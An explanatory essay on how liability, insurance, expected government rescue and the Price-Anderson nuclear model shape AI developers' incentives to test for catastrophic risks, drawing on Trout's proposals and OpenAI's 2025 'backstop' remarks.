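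In the invented example, an insurer covering the $30 million in lawsuits would charge $1.2 million if the developer tests and $3 million if it doesn't, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. Testing would save the developer $1.8 million in premiums and $600,000 in expected lost business. The total, $2.4 million, is more than the $2 million cost of testing, so the developer would test.

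This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer tests. If it charged everyone the same premium, testing would save only the $600,000, and the developer would stop testing. The insurer would need access to the company and would probably hire specialists to inspect it. Insurance would therefore still involve auditors, but the insurer would choose and pay them. That would be an improvement, because the insurer would lose money if they were too lenient.

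Insurers can make mistakes too, especially with little past data. A developer with a 4% chance of a serious claim each year has a 66% chance of going ten years without one. At 10% a year, the chance is still 35%. An insurer with a clean ten-year record might therefore be good at judging risk or might have been lucky. Developers would favor whichever insurer charged least, even one that had underestimated the danger. An insurer also has no financial reason to worry about losses above its policy limit, a serious weakness when the feared losses are enormous.

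Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for those risks. Such purchasing rules would be easier to introduce than a general insurance law, and would give insurers some experience before a state made cover compulsory.

Insurance can work alongside audits, but not if certification blocks all lawsuits. The insurer would then have no claims to pay and no reason to care whether the certifier had done its job.

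## Who is expected to pay or step in after an AI disaster

An insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, and a developer can pay only what it owns. If an AI disaster did more damage than that, either the victims would bear the rest or the state would step in. A developer that expects this has less reason to prevent the disaster. The theory behind this problem is solid, and the American nuclear industry has operated under one response to it since 1957. There is much less evidence about what AI developers expect.

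### How an expected rescue weakens care

A firm is judgment-proof when it has done more harm than its assets can pay for. A company with $1 billion loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $1 billion or $50 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Even a firm that could pay can become less careful if it expects a rescue, a problem called charity hazard.

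In the invented example, a flawed release causes $100 million of harm, and the developer bears $40 million of it. Internal testing costs the developer $2 million and cuts the chance of such a release from 10% to 4%, which saves it $2.4 million on average. If the developer expects the state to cover another $10 million, its own share falls to $30 million. Testing then saves it only $1.8 million, less than the testing costs, so it stops testing. The state's help costs taxpayers $1 million on average, but the expected harm rises from $4 million to $10 million.

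Even an uncertain rescue can lead the developer to stop testing. It stops once its expected loss from a flaw falls below about $33 million, which happens if there is more than a two-in-three chance of a $10 million rescue or more than a one-in-three chance of a $20 million rescue.

A developer with only $30 million in assets would also stop testing, even without help from the state, because it can't lose more than it has. Its victims would be worse off than with the rescue, because nobody would pay the remaining $10 million.

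Public help weakens a developer's incentive to be careful only when it spares the developer a loss. The developer never expected to pay for $60 million of the harm, so its incentives don't change if the state compensates victims for part of that amount. They also don't change if the state pays victims quickly and then recovers the money from the developer.

### Could the developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they were losing money and had few assets to sell, but might have been able to raise the sum if their investors stayed calm. Trout works for a start-up that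 sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

In earlier work, Trout treated AI companies' inability to pay the damages they might owe as the industry's main problem, and he was surprised to conclude that it probably isn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and he thinks the race for market share matters more.

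He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by May 2026 investors valued it at more than ten times that. However, the $20 billion is an estimate of what insurers could cover, and a disaster could cost far more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident did over $90 billion of damage. A developer that could survive a $20 billion bill might not survive one that large.

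Owners also lose their future profits if the firm goes bankrupt, which can make the firm more careful than its present assets would suggest. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms take this extra care if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If poor profits are the more likely cause, firms take even less care than their limited assets would predict. Trout puts many AI start-ups in the second group because falling behind a competitor threatens them sooner than a rare disaster does.

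### When the state is likely to step in

According to Trout, charity hazard requires at least two conditions. The disaster must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up. He thinks the first condition holds until someone can rule out the worst risks, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He considers the second increasingly likely because American administrations of both parties have come to see AI as vital. Few people would believe a government that promised never to help.

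After an AI disaster, the state might send emergency teams to contain the damage or give relief to victims, instead of bailing out an insolvent developer. If the developer never repays these costs, it has shifted them to taxpayers, even if it was never close to bankruptcy. Cheap loans or new government contracts after the disaster would also subsidize the developer.

A government can fairly easily refuse to save a company's shareholders, but it can hardly refuse to restore a power grid. The practical way to recover the cost of an emergency response is to charge the developer afterwards, which works only if the developer still has money.

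According to Trout, there is also reason to expect less charity because a disaster may turn the public and regulators against the industry. A developer that expects this backlash has more reason to be careful. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry became less profitable and grew more slowly. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

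Trout considers backlash and bailout mutually exclusive to some extent. Fukushima suggests that this extent is limited, because the Japanese government had to intervene financially even though there was also a backlash. Shareholders and managers care about both. A developer might expect the state to pay some of the damages and still fear being shut down for years.

The other counterexample is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Trout took what he calls a cursory look and found that government charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. This is one case, and BP, the main company involved, was rich enough to pay enormous bills. A start-up whose model caused a comparable disaster might be unable to reimburse the government.

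### What OpenAI asked for

The best-known evidence of a developer's expectations concerns data centre financing. ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’* reports that in early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She spoke of a federal "backstop" or guarantee for the loans for its computing infrastructure. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing". The planned expansion would cost more than $1 trillion, and nobody knew how long the data centres would remain useful.

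Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that, after heavy criticism, Friar wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Her revised statement, quoted in Wheeler's *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025), said that American strength in technology requires the private sector and government to play their parts. Altman wrote on X that governments should not pick winners or losers, and insisted that OpenAI's revenue would grow rapidly.

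OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of support. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists two letters to the White House's science and technology office. In March 2025 OpenAI called for tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a tax credit for semiconductors to the wider AI supply chain. Friar's retraction was about OpenAI's own commitments, so it doesn't contradict these industry-wide requests.

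Warren, a Democrat and a critic of OpenAI's finances, accused the company of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public cover its potential losses. She gave Altman until 13 February 2026 to explain when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout.

None of the requests on Warren's list concerns a safety failure. A loan guarantee pays lenders if the borrower defaults, whatever the reason, and a tax credit makes a data centre cheaper to build. Neither compensates people harmed by a model. The remarks by Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, are therefore evidence that she thought the state might share a financial risk, but only weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI expects a government rescue after an AI disaster.

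Government support for a developer's financing could still make such a rescue more likely. Suppose a government has guaranteed $50 billion of a developer's loans, and a disaster leaves the developer facing $5 billion in damages that it can't pay. If the developer fails, the government owes the lenders $50 billion, minus whatever the data centres sell for. Paying the $5 billion could cost the government much less. Lenders with a guarantee would also have less reason to ask whether the developer's safety practices put their money at risk.

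A cap on liability would have a more direct effect because it would reduce the developer's $40 million share of the harm in the example. The American nuclear industry has had such a cap for almost 70 years.

### How the nuclear industry pays

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance and a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them both. The Congressional Research Service sets out the layers of cover as they stood in 2025:

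| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 participating reactors, in equal shares of up to about $158 million | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more each | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides, and the act names no source of money | No set amount |

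The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Operators pay for the first layer in advance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and victims might have to wait.

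In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers had money ready for families by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave, and they later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no accident since has exceeded the first layer of insurance.

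A Fukushima-sized accident in the United States would exceed the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for three reactors failing at one American site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half of Fukushima's reported damage. Critics of the act call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that the act gives victims an assured source of money, which they might not get by suing a bankrupt company.

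The act also gives an operator less financial reason to be careful. Suppose an operator with a single reactor causes $10 billion of damage. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors pay the remaining $9.5 billion in equal shares per reactor. The operator that caused the damage pays $100 million, or 1% of the total. It still has other reasons to be careful, because it would also lose a valuable plant and perhaps its licence.

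The other nuclear operators would pay most of the rest, which gives them a reason to monitor one another's safety. They did little of this at first, apparently because having to pay for another operator's accident seemed a remote prospect. Trout notes that Congress added the shared layer in 1975, and that the operators set up an effective inspection body only after Three Mile Island.

The US Energy Department uses a different arrangement for the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. It can cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so taxpayers ultimately pay. To keep the contractors careful, the department can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. These penalties can apply even if no accident happens. A government that protected AI testing contractors from lawsuits would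 need something similar, though fines may not deter every contractor. Fines on non-profit nuclear contractors, for example, can't exceed the management fee under their contract.

### A government guarantee with a price

The federal government originally guaranteed nuclear operators' liabilities above their private insurance and charged a fee for each plant. The fee depended on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce it by choosing a smaller reactor but not by running the reactor more safely.

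The hypothetical developer would respond in the same way. If the state charged a flat $1 million for its promise of $10 million, the developer would pay it whether or not it tested, and still wouldn't test. But if the fee were $1 million without testing and $400,000 with it, testing would save $600,000 in fees and $1.8 million in expected losses. That is again a total of $2.4 million, so the developer would test.

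In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed a compulsory federal guarantee for AI developers with fees of this kind. It would cover disasters too large for private insurers and apply to any model whose training exceeded a set amount of computing. The government would set the fees roughly as follows:

1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates the cost of each.
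2. Every year or so, the government asks experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster is if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing.
3. The answers produce a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. Developers pay a fee for each training run. Only those that took part in the last survey may train a new frontier model.

If the experts estimate that a model of a certain size has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. Trout expects a survey to be cheaper than government inspections and to draw on knowledge that developers would otherwise keep to themselves.

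To give the experts a reason to answer honestly, Trout would pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will say, and an answer earns more if it is more common than predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say that a disaster is likely, but the average prediction was 20%, those who gave that answer receive a bonus. People tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves, so an expert's honest answer is usually the one most likely to be more common than predicted. This holds only if the experts expect most of the others to be honest too.

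Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the payments for honesty very large, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. With the second method, a developer could still raise its competitors' fees by giving high estimates, so a pact to keep all estimates low would be hard to maintain. But such a pact might last, because the same few companies would answer the survey every year and have many chances to punish any company that broke it. Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

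He also wants independent experts to far outnumber the developers. But such experts are scarce, and many have ties to the developers.

Even honest experts can be wrong, and disasters are too rare for them to learn from their errors. In 1975 an official study estimated that a reactor core would suffer serious damage once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1981 analysis found that insurers' premiums implied a rate of about once in 400 years, and later accident data showed that the insurers had been closer. The insurers stood to lose money if they were wrong, whereas the experts in Trout's survey would be paid for answering honestly, whether or not their answers were accurate.

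Another weakness is that Trout bases the fee on computing, much as the nuclear fee was based on power output. He wants developers to learn from their fees which risks they must reduce, but two developers who use the same amount of computing could pay the same fee even if only one tests carefully. The careful developer would pay less only if the survey covered each developer's precautions, and the experts would then need to see those precautions themselves.

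Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, but nothing if one developer gave $4 million alone. This encourages developers to agree on useful research, but it also gives a single developer a reason to pose as several.

Trout accepts that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing. In his 2025 article, he puts more weight on compulsory private insurance, ideally through a single insurer owned jointly by the developers, and warns that a badly designed government guarantee would create severe moral hazard. No guarantee could pay out after a disaster that killed everyone, so in that case the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training.

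### Evidence that expected rescue changes conduct

Trout argues that AI developers have reason to expect a rescue, but he doesn't measure whether this makes any of them less careful. He cites signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Some reportedly rushed their safety tests, OpenAI disbanded a team that worked on controlling future AI systems, and about 70% of machine learning researchers in one survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He attributes these signs mainly to competition. But a developer that counted on a rescue might behave the same way, so we can't tell from these signs which cause is responsible.

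Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that firms take less care when they have too few assets to pay for accidents, and that compulsory insurance can help. He also cites evidence that the American government's terrorism insurance programme, which shares insurers' losses, created moral hazard among insurers compared with similar programmes abroad. But people who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, apparently because they are more anxious or cautious to begin with.

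It is hard to say how well any of this applies to AI, because the accidents of 2026 were too small to force a government to choose between rescuing a developer and letting it fail. California responded to the Hugging Face attack by suing OpenAI. If a state capped developers' liability, and companies had to disclose how much testing they did, researchers could run a better test by comparing the amount of testing before and after the cap.
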